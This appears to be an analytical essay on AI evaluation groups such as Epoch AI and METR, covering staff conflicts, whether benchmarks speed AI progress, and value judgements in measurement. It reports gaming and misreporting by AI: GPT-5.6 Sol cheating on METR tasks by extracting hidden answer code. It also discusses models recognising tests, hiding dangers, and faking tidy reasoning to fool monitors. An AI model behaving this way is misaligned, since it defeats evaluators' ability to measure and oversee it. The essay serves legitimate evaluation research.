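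The claim about "confirmation" goes further than the evidence. The launch showed that people had moved from Epoch to a company trying to speed up automation, but not that Epoch's research had moved in the same direction. Some of Epoch's work was close to what Mechanize sells, though. Epoch had been developing a benchmark for AI agents that use computers, and had piloted tests on software engineering and remote work.

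The timing of the departures was also awkward. Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay at Epoch for about a month after the launch. During that time they would have had a financial stake in a company whose value depends on the AI progress that Epoch measures. Many governments restrict the jobs officials can take after leaving office, partly to avoid suspicion in cases like this. Epoch could have reduced the conflict by taking both men off its benchmark work on the day they announced the company.

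### Did the founders misuse donors' money?

Some critics accused the founders of betraying Epoch's donors. Their argument went roughly like this:

1. Donors supported Epoch because they wanted AI development to go safely.
2. Their money gave the founders training, a reputation and research results.
3. The founders are now using these to speed up AI, which makes it more dangerous.

The first premise has some support. Epoch's largest donor made its first grant under a programme on the risks of advanced AI. Epoch had also raised money and advertised jobs among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many of them fear an AI catastrophe. In early 2023 Epoch had been raising money to last until September 2025, a long time in AI. One critic asked whether it should return unspent donations if its views had changed since it received them.

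But a donor can want better information about AI because of its dangers without expecting the researchers to share that concern forever. The critic who made the accusation most directly first wrote that the donors wanted to slow AI down, but later corrected this to say that they wanted to use trends in AI capabilities to make AI safer. If the corrected version is right, the donors got what they paid for, because Epoch published its data and forecasts.

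Barnett replied that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing down AI and that, as far as he knew, the grant that had supported him set no such condition. He wrote that Mechanize had separate funding, and he found it absurd that past donors should have a permanent claim on what a former employee does. He also denied that the company would make meaningful use of benchmarks, data or tools from his earlier jobs. One critic objected that "meaningful" could be interpreted broadly, and Barnett answered that nobody had offered any evidence against him.

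In June, Sevilla wrote that Epoch may negotiate a deal at a fair price when staff want to make money from work they did there. Mechanize is not on Epoch's November 2026 list of clients and partners, but the list omits some small contracts and might not include a sale of this kind. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Mechanize acquired any of Epoch's work.

A lifelong duty to donors seems excessive, but critics could base the same complaint on a duty that expires. One critic imagined a lawyer who spends several years at an environmental charity, learns the trade at its expense and then goes straight to a well-paid job at a logging company. Most people would think less of that lawyer, even if the charity's contract allowed the move. The comparison works only if Epoch, like the charity, had a cause that its staff had joined to serve.

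Epoch's defenders say that neither the OpenAI-funded benchmark nor Mechanize undermined its neutrality. They argue that Epoch set out to study where AI was going and never promised to be a safety group. They could also point to Hobbhahn, who left for safety work at Apollo Research. His departure is good evidence that Epoch did not train people for one side only. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about donors, because Hobbhahn's new job served the purpose of Epoch's largest donor, whereas Mechanize arguably worked against it.

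Epoch's donors seem to have been less troubled than the critics. Coefficient Giving granted Epoch $8.5 million in the month Mechanize launched and has given far more since. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made two grants to Epoch in 2026. These donors may still have disliked what Besiroglu did, but they evidently still valued Epoch's work.

The critics' best argument is that when staff leave to profit from faster AI, Epoch may find it harder to keep the variety of opinion on which its neutrality depends. A group that studies AI makes fewer mistakes if it employs people who disagree, and it learns more if outsiders talk to its staff freely. After such departures, donors may insist that Epoch hire only people who share their fears, and outsiders may become more guarded. But stopping staff from leaving for companies like Mechanize would also reduce the variety of opinion, since people who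 are optimistic about AI would have less reason to join.

### The founders' answer to the safety argument

The dispute over donors would matter much less if Mechanize's work were not dangerous. In November 2025, its founders tried to show that it is not. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book predicts that a superhuman AI trained with today's methods would have alien goals and would kill everyone while pursuing them.

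Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which shaped humans to spread their genes but left them with unexpected tastes, such as a love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could act on the brain only through the genome, which holds none of what a person learns in life, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the model directly. They think training is more like raising a child, whose values usually reflect the surrounding culture.

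They also reject the claim that humanity will have only one chance to get this right. They argue that AI systems will pass through many stages between harmless and all-powerful, so developers can find and fix problems along the way, as engineers did with cars and planes. Their main complaint is that the book's theory makes no testable predictions about current systems. The book's examples of bad behaviour, such as blackmail and antisemitic outbursts, seem to them more human than alien.

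Readers raised two good objections. Some dangers might appear only in systems capable enough to hide them, so their absence today would not be very reassuring. And an AI with ordinary human faults could be catastrophic if it were far more powerful than any person. The founders' point about gradual progress partly answers the first objection, but only if warning signs appear early enough and companies act on them.

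Even if the essay completely refuted Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that would not show that Mechanize is safe. The book makes an extreme prediction, and many people who want slower progress worry about less dramatic harms, such as mass unemployment or a few companies gaining too much power. The essay also doesn't settle whether the founders treated Epoch's donors fairly, since people can betray someone's trust even if that person's fears turn out to be wrong.

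### Sevilla's personal views

During the Mechanize dispute, Sevilla posted his opinions on X. He supported faster AI development on balance, so that people could benefit from it earlier, and opposed export controls on AI technology. He expected nearly full automation of society by about 2045. He was not very worried about a violent AI takeover, but did worry about concentration of power and "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over more work and decisions. He put the chance that AI would be bad for humans overall at 15%.

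His reasons were partly personal. He wrote that it might make a big difference to some of his older relatives whether rapid AI-driven growth came in 10 years or 20. He would refuse to wait a century for AI even if the delay cut the risk of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting if it cut the risk a hundredfold. He added that he should not make such a decision alone.

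Some critics unfairly took this as proof that Sevilla, the head of Epoch, did not care about catastrophe. He sees a 15% chance of a bad outcome and names the ways it could happen. But he does give more weight to people alive today than many of Epoch's early supporters do. He said he had co-founded Epoch partly to gather evidence on AI risk, and had become more sceptical of the risk as he learned more.

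Sevilla insisted that his views were not those of his staff or of Epoch. This separation is easiest to believe for individual findings, because Epoch publishes much of its data, and other people can check it and use it for their own purposes. Sevilla noted that the scenario *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* both rely heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with their outlook. As a rough test, if his opinions shaped the data, the data should have shifted as he grew less worried, and none of the critics pointed to such a shift.

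A director's views are much harder to keep out of the choice of projects. A director who feared a violent takeover might spend the next grant on testing whether models can deceive their developers, while one impatient for economic growth might spend it on studying what could hold growth back. Both studies could be accurate, yet they would give readers different ideas of what matters about AI. Epoch AI openly says it has an "opinionated view" on which questions are most important, and its director presumably has a lot of influence on that view.

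Sevilla's openness about his opinions lets readers look for this kind of bias. Epoch was less careful with its official account, which shared the Mechanize announcement on X and wished the founders luck. Some people took this as an endorsement. It may have been just a courtesy to departing colleagues, but Epoch could have left the good wishes to individual staff. The repost is hard to reconcile with Epoch's neutral position on AI progress, which Sevilla set out in an essay on its mission seven weeks after the launch.

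The repost is the only point in the Mechanize episode where Epoch as an organisation came close to taking a side on AI progress. Epoch stayed neutral on policy, since Sevilla gave his opinion on export controls as his own. The critics offered no example of a slanted finding, though the founders' last month at Epoch gave readers a reason to look for one and briefly weakened its independence. People were angriest that Epoch had helped to train the founders of a company that wants to speed up AI. That complaint is about the effect of Epoch's work, and Epoch has never claimed that this effect is neutral.

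## Does publishing capability measurements speed up AI development?

An organisation that takes no position on AI progress can still speed it up if the careful measurements it publishes draw money and effort into AI. This could happen in at least four ways, and each needs its own evidence.

### How a measurement could speed up progress

**A benchmark becomes a training target.** Developers run a benchmark on each new version of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. They may also train the model on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of METR's longer tasks come from a collection with published descriptions, which a developer could use to choose training material. The benchmark has sped up AI development if this training makes models better at long computer tasks in general, but if it helps only with the test, the score rises without making the model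 much more useful.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and commissioned hundreds of problems for it, which is good evidence that companies want such tests. It is weaker evidence that the tests make models better, and OpenAI denies that FrontierMath guided the development of o1 or o3.

**A trend line attracts investment.** Investors can use the trend to estimate what AI will be able to do by the time their investment pays off, whereas a single score shows only what it can do today. Their money buys chips and data centres, which developers use to train more capable models.

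**A public ranking sharpens competition.** Roose writes in his New York Times article about METR's chart that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores. An employee of a leading AI company disagrees. The companies care less about benchmarks than outsiders think, this person says, because ordinary customers don't know the results. The employee adds that the company has its own reasons to want models that can do long tasks, and that METR's benchmark has "nothing to do with it". The employee knows more than a journalist about what happens inside the company, but also has a reason to play down the rivalry.

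Even if rankings affect competition, they don't always make it more dangerous. Researchers who built a mathematical model of an AI race found that public knowledge of everyone's capabilities was the most dangerous condition only when extra investment in capability almost guaranteed victory. When luck played a larger part, hiding capabilities was more dangerous than revealing them.

**Forecasts can be self-fulfilling.** If each company expects its rivals to double their models' time horizon every four months, it may hire and buy computers to match that pace, which helps make the forecast come true. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals.

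### The case against the time-horizon chart

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore*, a June 2026 essay by a contributor to METR's tasks, relies heavily on a comparison between METR's chart and Moore's law. Gordon Moore, himself a chipmaker, said in 2000 that his law had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly than the curve, so they all invested enough to keep up. Carver Mead, who named the law, said in 1992 that it was about human activity and "what you're allowed to believe". The essayist thinks METR's chart likewise causes progress as well as predicting it. On this argument, the chart could speed up AI even if no company trained a model on METR's tasks.

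The essayist's best evidence is Sequoia Capital's advice to bet on the trend. Sequoia told founders that the ambitious version of their plans had become the realistic one, so at least some business planning draws on the chart. The essay also mentions an Atlantic article that used the chart as evidence against an AI bubble, and an OpenAI employee who joked that global stock markets depended on it.

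But Sequoia Capital was also enthusiastic because it thought Claude Code and other coding agents had crossed an important threshold in the previous few weeks. It thanked ten people for reviewing drafts, including Noam Brown of OpenAI and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic. Investors who can try the products and talk to the people who build them would probably have been excited even without METR. The chart may still have helped them explain their case to others, which could matter when a fund has to persuade its partners.

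The essayist also argues that the chart helps the wrong people. AI companies and their investors profit from automation, while everyone else bears much of the risk of lost jobs or catastrophe. Many people already learn what AI can do by using it, although their impressions may be six months out of date. If the chart mainly helps companies and investors to plan, it gives them an advantage over the public.

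The best counter-argument the essayist can find is that the chart also informs governments. There is some support for this, since the time horizon was the main input to the timeline forecast in *AI 2027*, which according to *The "Length" of "Horizons"* reached millions of people, including the Vice President of the United States. But an official who reads such a forecast isn't necessarily better informed, because according to the same source, these forecasts have spread unwarranted confidence about when advanced AI will arrive.

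The essayist wants METR to keep measuring, but to do more of the kind of measurement that implies how developers should build AI. A monitorability test, for example, checks whether people or other AI systems can catch a model misbehaving, often by reading its written reasoning. An organisation that publishes the score is in effect telling developers to make their models easier to monitor. The essayist praises METR's work on such tests and most of its other research.

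If companies compete over published scores, this proposal would put that competition to better use by encouraging them to make their models easier to monitor. But as with other benchmarks, developers could game it, in this case by training a model to write tidy reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Monitorability tests also can't replace capability tests, because hidden reasoning is a much bigger problem in more capable models.

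### Did progress speed up before the chart appeared?

METR released the chart on 19 March 2025. A reader who replied to *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* pointed out that the chart can't have affected any model released before then, up to and including Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The chart's early history strengthens this reply. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, Rein, a co-author of the chart, recalls that a colleague drew the first version in December 2024. It used only that year's models and already showed time horizons doubling about every four months. The slower figure of seven months came later, when the team added models going back to 2019. So progress had sped up before anybody outside METR could have seen the chart.

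Another plausible cause of the change is that developers had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates that time horizons used to grow about threefold a year and have grown about tenfold a year since 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing, because developers will no longer be able to increase that share so quickly.

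This timing means the chart can't have started the faster trend, but it could have helped to sustain it. When Rein gave the interview, the four-month trend was still holding, with no obvious further jump after publication. He warned that 10 or 15 data points are too few to tell such trends apart with confidence. Six months is also too short to test the investment argument, because a fund that saw the chart in March 2025 would have needed time to raise money, and a developer would have needed more time to build a data centre and train a model in it.

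The reader who raised the timing also argued that AI progress follows scaling laws, which don't depend on anyone's will and so are closer to physics than to Moore's law. This point is weaker because scaling laws don't determine how much computing power people choose to pay for.

METR may also have followed the companies' priorities. Rein says METR chose to measure software engineering and AI research partly because developers were already concentrating on them, and partly because these skills matter most to the dangers METR studies. So a company that works hard on what METR measures may have had that goal before METR began measuring it.

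### The reply from METR

One METR researcher, writing personally, replied to a reader who thought long-task ability was one of the last things AI companies should try to maximise. The researcher accepted that drawing attention to the time horizon during a boom would almost inevitably add to the hype, but still thought the project did far more good than harm. AI companies already believe in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and openly aim for it, but the public doesn't know this. A chart showing how close it might be should therefore change the public's beliefs much more than the companies'.

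The researcher also named signs that would suggest the opposite, that the chart's main effect was to attract investment in self-improving AI:

- Companies would ask METR how to make their models better at working by themselves.
- Business customers would choose between AI products by time horizon.
- Leaked or published company plans would set targets such as a 16-hour time horizon by the second quarter.

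METR made several choices that may limit the hype. It doesn't colour the models on its chart by company or publish a leaderboard. It keeps many tasks private, though mainly to stop models from training on them. It discusses risks in several parts of the original paper and has published caveats and follow-up studies. For example, METR (2026) explains that its tasks can't support any estimate of a 99% time horizon. METR could also release results less often or seek less publicity, but the researcher found neither option appealing at present.

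These measures are modest. Anyone can tell from the models' names which company is ahead, and the investors who cite the chart seem to pay little attention to its caveats.

Outsiders can't check the first two signs very well, because requests to METR and negotiations with business customers are usually private. METR could help by publishing how many such requests it receives.

Company plans are easier to check, and the evidence from them is mixed. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would build an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. It later said it had finished the intern on time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the milestone includes tasks that would take a skilled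 researcher several days. OpenAI therefore describes the result in human working time, much as METR does.

OpenAI has since gone further by reporting how often its agents complete research tasks of different lengths, in a November update titled *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Google publishes similar figures from its own work, as Naam notes when arguing that METR's trend exaggerates what AI can do in practice.

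None of this quite matches the researcher's third sign. OpenAI was aiming for a research assistant, not a score on METR's chart, and measuring a task by how long it takes a person is obvious enough that a company could have thought of it independently. Measurement organisations clearly do influence how companies describe their progress. For example, OpenAI used a framework from Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six phases of research. That doesn't show that they speed progress up, although a company that reports a number every few months will presumably want it to rise.

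The new figures also support one of METR's arguments. OpenAI says the law should require AI companies to publish signs of self-improvement. If companies publish such data, investors will see it whether or not METR keeps measuring. If METR stopped, the public would mainly lose an outside check.

### Christiano's argument for sharing

In July 2023, the evaluation team that became METR was part of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano led. At the team's request, Christiano wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, speaking only for himself. He wanted the team to share more, including its tasks, its results and even small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the results.

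Christiano's main argument is that people who underestimate AI make dangerous mistakes. A developer that underestimates its model won't spend enough on protecting it from thieves. Even a careful developer might wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from real use, and so trust the results of a test that the model recognised. Governments also tend to respond to what AI can do, so they may act too late if they don't know its capabilities. Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

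He accepted that sharing would also speed up AI development, but his "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times larger than the harm from this. He thought the people pushing AI forward already understood the models best and had the least to learn from published tests. He also thought they were already spending so much that extra enthusiasm would add relatively little.

His most unusual argument is that faster progress now can mean slower progress later. If developers make the easy improvements today, those improvements won't be available for a sudden burst in a few years. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later. He also guessed that a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much later, when powerful AI exists and researchers can study it directly. In symbols, the net gain from losing one day now is

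$$\text{net gain} = rv - 1$$

where $r$ is the number of days gained back later and $v$ is the value of a later day compared with a day now. With Christiano's guesses of $r = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, the gain and the loss cancel exactly. He considered any value of $r$ from 0 to 0.9 reasonable. With $v = 2$, that range runs from losing the whole day to gaining the equivalent of 0.8 days. The argument therefore can't establish by itself that acceleration is harmless, because the answer depends on a quantity nobody has measured.

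Progress has not obviously slowed since 2023, though one might expect a slowdown if developers had used up the easy improvements early. This doesn't clearly refute the idea that they did, because progress might have been even faster without the earlier work.

Another of Christiano's arguments looks weaker now. He thought agents built from language models were an unusually safe kind of AI, because they worked in steps that people could read and might become very useful before they learned to cheat at their tasks. A critic in the discussion of his essay expected developers to rely more on reinforcement learning over whole tasks, which makes a model more likely to find shortcuts. That is roughly what happened. By 2026, according to the reader who defended METR's chart on its timing, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR could not give it a proper time horizon.

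The critic still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall, which is consistent because Christiano's case for informing the public doesn't depend on agents being safe. If agents are more dangerous than he expected, people have even more reason to know what they can do, though speeding up their development would also do more harm.

Other people who worried about AI mostly agreed with him at the time. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy and now at METR, asked 47 senior people working on catastrophic AI risk whether the foundation should fund better capability measurements. She told them she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits outweighed that harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Nate Soares, one of the four, feared that the tests would give a false sense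 of security and that nobody had a workable plan for responding to bad results.

The survey shows that Christiano's view was not eccentric, but it does not show that the view was correct. Cotra chose the recipients, and one reader objected that an independent party should have run the survey because Cotra had influence over funding in the field and could see who gave which answer. The respondents also answered before METR's chart existed and investors began quoting it.

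### What evidence could settle the question?

Roose writes that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of keeping METR's curve rising. They have spent the money, but they would want more capable models even without the chart, because they can sell them. Better models could produce both the rising curve and the investment. AI may also be speeding up its own development. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study in November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. With so many causes, the fact that investment and time horizons have risen together is almost no evidence about whether the chart contributed.

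Researchers can't observe an otherwise identical world in which METR never published, but they could test parts of the argument. METR publishes its estimates only after a model is public, often some time later, so researchers could check whether AI share prices move when METR posts a surprising score, separately from when the model comes out. If prices respond to the model's release but not to the score, investors are probably learning little from METR. If prices do respond to the score, that would be good evidence for the first step of the investment argument, but it wouldn't show that the money later made AI better.

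The training argument needs a different test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that separates benchmarks on which a leading AI company has publicly reported a score from those on which none has. The method estimates each model's ability from each group, then tests whether the difference is larger than random divisions of the benchmarks would produce. A large difference could mean that companies train for the benchmarks they publicise, or that they publicise the benchmarks on which their models already do well.

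A measurement organisation could test whether publishing benchmarks speeds up progress on them by writing 20 similar benchmarks, publishing ten chosen at random and keeping the rest private. If models improved faster on the published ones over the next year, publication would almost certainly be the reason. Even then, companies might have moved effort from one skill to another without speeding up AI as a whole.

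METR could learn more about how investors react to its estimates by delaying each new one by a random number of weeks, so that publication would no longer tend to coincide with other AI news. But METR set out to inform the public, and it would be withholding results that people might need.

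## Can the choice and wording of a measurement be free of values?

To publish a time horizon, METR's researchers have to decide which tasks to set, what counts as success and how to title the graph. If these decisions depend on what the researchers consider good or harmful, an organisation can't keep its values out of its results just by not stating them. Philosophers have argued for more than 70 years about whether scientists can make such decisions without relying on their values.

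### The value-free ideal

According to the value-free ideal, moral and political values should play no part in judging whether the evidence supports a scientific claim. The ideal allows values elsewhere, so a scientist may choose to study malaria because it kills children, or refuse to run an experiment that would hurt people. Epoch AI's "opinionated view" about which questions matter is compatible with the ideal, as long as those opinions don't decide the answers. The philosopher Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, traces this division to the 1930s and 1940s, when philosophers wanted to hold science above the brutal cultural differences of the time. They separated how a scientist arrives at an idea from how the scientist justifies it, and held that only reason and evidence should count in the justification.

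The best-known objection comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Philosophers now call it the argument from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. No amount of evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this decision must depend on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but we would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been, before the first atomic explosion, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

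Rudner gave no formula, but one follows from the usual rule for decisions under uncertainty, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose an evaluator thinks that a model is dangerous with probability $p$ and has to decide whether to announce it. A false alarm would cost $F$, a missed warning would cost $M$, and being right costs nothing. The expected cost of an announcement is $(1-p)F$, and the expected cost of silence is $pM$. The evaluator should therefore make the announcement when

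$$(1-p)F < pM, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If an evaluator thinks a missed warning is nine times as bad as a false alarm ($F = 1$, $M = 9$), the threshold is 10%. Another evaluator might think a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed warning, perhaps because it could lead a government to ban a useful technology. With $F = 9$ and $M = 1$, the threshold is 90%. If both put the probability of danger at 40%, the first will announce a danger and the second will not, although they agree about the evidence.

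The announcement is the last of many such decisions. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that the consequences of error also matter when scientists choose methods, sort data and interpret results. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats, for which pathologists had examined slides of the animals' livers. Another expert examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists did so for the paper industry in 1990. Each examination produced a different tumour count. The seven pathologists couldn't agree on every slide, so they voted. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after their count.

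A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as cancer protects the public at the industry's expense, and one who counts none of them does the reverse. The usual remedy is to hide which animals received the chemical, but this couldn't fully work here because the higher doses had also damaged the liver in ways the pathologists could see. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but testing even 200 rats for two years cost about $3 million.

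Douglas accepts values in an *indirect* role, where they help scientists decide how much evidence to demand. But she rejects a *direct* role for them in reading the data, as when a pathologist sees no tumour because he would like the chemical to be safe.

### Can researchers leave the decision to others?

Many specialists now reject the value-free ideal, according to Dressel (2022), but it still has defenders. Jeffrey (1956) was one of the first to answer Rudner. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, he argued that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children must be very sure the batch is safe, while a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys can accept more risk. A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" could easily be wrong for one of them. If the laboratory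 reports a probability instead, each can apply their own threshold.

This advice suits measurement organisations, whose results reach investors, campaigners and governments at once. If both evaluators above published their figure of 40%, readers could see that the two disagreed only about the costs.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 40% has to accept the hypothesis that it is 40%, and so must again decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view. He also admitted that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving a probability for each one. Rudner's point matters most when the probability is hard to estimate. An evaluator who could honestly defend either 10% or 40% might well choose according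 to which mistake seems worse.

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, offers a more practical defence, which is that scientists can weaken a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. If experts can't agree on a probability, they can give a range of outcomes, or failing that, an order of magnitude. Betz's model is the United Nations' climate panel (IPCC), which Pielke accused of stealth advocacy. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel still has to translate its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues more generally that people who advise governments can't avoid value judgements, partly because of the form their reports must take. For instance, an adviser who must choose between "likely" and "very likely" has to round her real opinion up or down, and the safer direction depends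 on how bad each error would be.

Other defenders think that moral values would make scientific judgements worse. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that scientists can eventually settle disputes about evidence because they share an interest in the truth, but that disputes about social values have no such common standard. They add that a threshold is less arbitrary if researchers fix it in advance. This is good practice because it stops researchers from moving the threshold once they know whom a result will help, but somebody still has to choose the threshold.

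METR follows some of this advice when it publishes a confidence interval with each time horizon. But it has to make many choices before it can calculate an interval. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors listed several in a note that METR published in January 2026. METR combines different people's times with a geometric mean. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, this gives two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Ordinary averages would have lengthened METR's task times by about 25%. METR also leaves out the hours of people who failed a task, and including them would have made tasks look longer still.

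The choice of tasks matters far more. When METR applied the same method to computer tasks that depend on vision, it found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's researchers probably had ordinary scientific reasons for all these choices, but each one affects how capable AI appears.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended on how it treated cheating. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

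| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The scoring rule can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the researchers discard the attempts that involved cheating and 70% if cheating counts as success. On METR's curve with $\beta = 1$, the model's time horizon would be 3.4, 8 or 18.7 hours, respectively.

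Each rule is defensible. A company that wants to use a model for real work should count cheating as failure, because it would otherwise pay for programs that pass their tests without doing the job. A researcher who wants to know what the model can do without cheating might discard attempts that involved it, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. Someone who worries about AI systems escaping their restrictions might count the cheating as success, because finding and exploiting a weakness in a test takes skill.

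The three rules would also support very different stories about progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from four months earlier, and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A sceptic could present this as a sign that progress had stalled. A figure of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, would look like a sudden leap. It is about 24 times the lowest estimate, so if time horizons double every four months, the choice of rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

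METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Discarding the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for the resulting estimate extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work. The 270-hour estimate is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Betz's method of weakening a claim until it is safe doesn't help much here, because a claim like "between five hours and five years" would be almost useless.

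METR still did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that the model had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. If Rudner is right, the conclusion includes a value judgement about how small the probability of danger had to be. METR gave no probability. If it had put the chance at 2%, a reader who thought a missed warning 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and so had a threshold of 1%, could have seen that METR's reassurance wasn't strong enough for them.

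The cheating could also be interpreted in more than one way. METR found it reassuring that such open misbehaviour had been discovered, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR also said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

### "AI slows down developers"

In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. They took 19% longer with the tools, but believed they had been faster. The hardest choice in reporting this result was about the title.

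METR expected people to share the main graph without reading the paper. In a note on how it communicates its research, METR says it first considered giving the graph the paper's title, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, but readers wouldn't have learned the result from it. It also considered "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The evidence for an overestimate was stronger than the evidence for a slowdown, because the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero but was far from what the developers had believed. METR also thought the overestimate was more likely to hold for other people and tools.

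METR started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added as much context as it could fit into the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size of their projects and the number of people and tasks. Many of its researchers had a motive to prefer a title that played down the slowdown. They think AI is advancing quickly and worry that humanity isn't prepared, and METR had recently published its chart of fast progress. But METR reasoned that its staff might be overestimating AI, in which case playing down the slowdown would mislead everyone else. METR was also confident that it had measured a real effect among these developers, and thought it should state that effect clearly.

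In Douglas's terms, values played an indirect role when METR added context because it had considered the harm a misunderstanding would do. They would have played a direct role if METR had dropped the slowdown because the result helped people who think AI is overhyped. But outsiders couldn't always tell the two apart. METR could have defended "Developers Overestimate Speedup" on statistical grounds alone, and nobody else would have known whether it chose those words for statistical reasons or out of worry.

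METR's 2026 follow-up estimated a speed-up instead, but AI tools had improved in the meantime, so it doesn't show that the first result was wrong. METR had suspected from the start that the slowdown might not hold for later models. Still, anyone who remembers only the words "AI slows down developers" now has an outdated belief, which was a foreseeable result of the title.

### Is the time-horizon graph accurate?

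METR took more care over the trial's title because many people had misread its earlier time-horizon graph as covering all kinds of work. METR later wished it had made the graph's limits clearer, for example in its blog post. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* found that many readers took the graph to mean that AI would replace most workers within five years, but argues that the graph is evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. METR's researchers had scored their longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale up to 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

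Witkin describes people using the graph to predict mass unemployment and threats to human survival, or a utopia in which nobody has to work. He thinks it provides almost no evidence for any of these predictions.

Some of Witkin's objections concern the human completion times on which the graph depends. He estimates that METR had only about three successful human attempts per task in its main collection. When METR tested some problems from its own software, the engineers who maintained that software finished 5 to 18 times faster than the outside testers. If the testers were unusually slow, the tasks were shorter than METR thought and the models less impressive. Witkin also thinks METR should arguably have made a different finding its main result, namely that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks.

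METR did not comment before Witkin's article came out, but others replied that slow testers would affect only the height of the curve. If every task really took a fifth as long, every time horizon would shrink by the same proportion and the doubling time wouldn't change. Witkin answers that the error probably isn't the same for every task, because an expert may save hours on a long task but hardly anything on one that takes two seconds.

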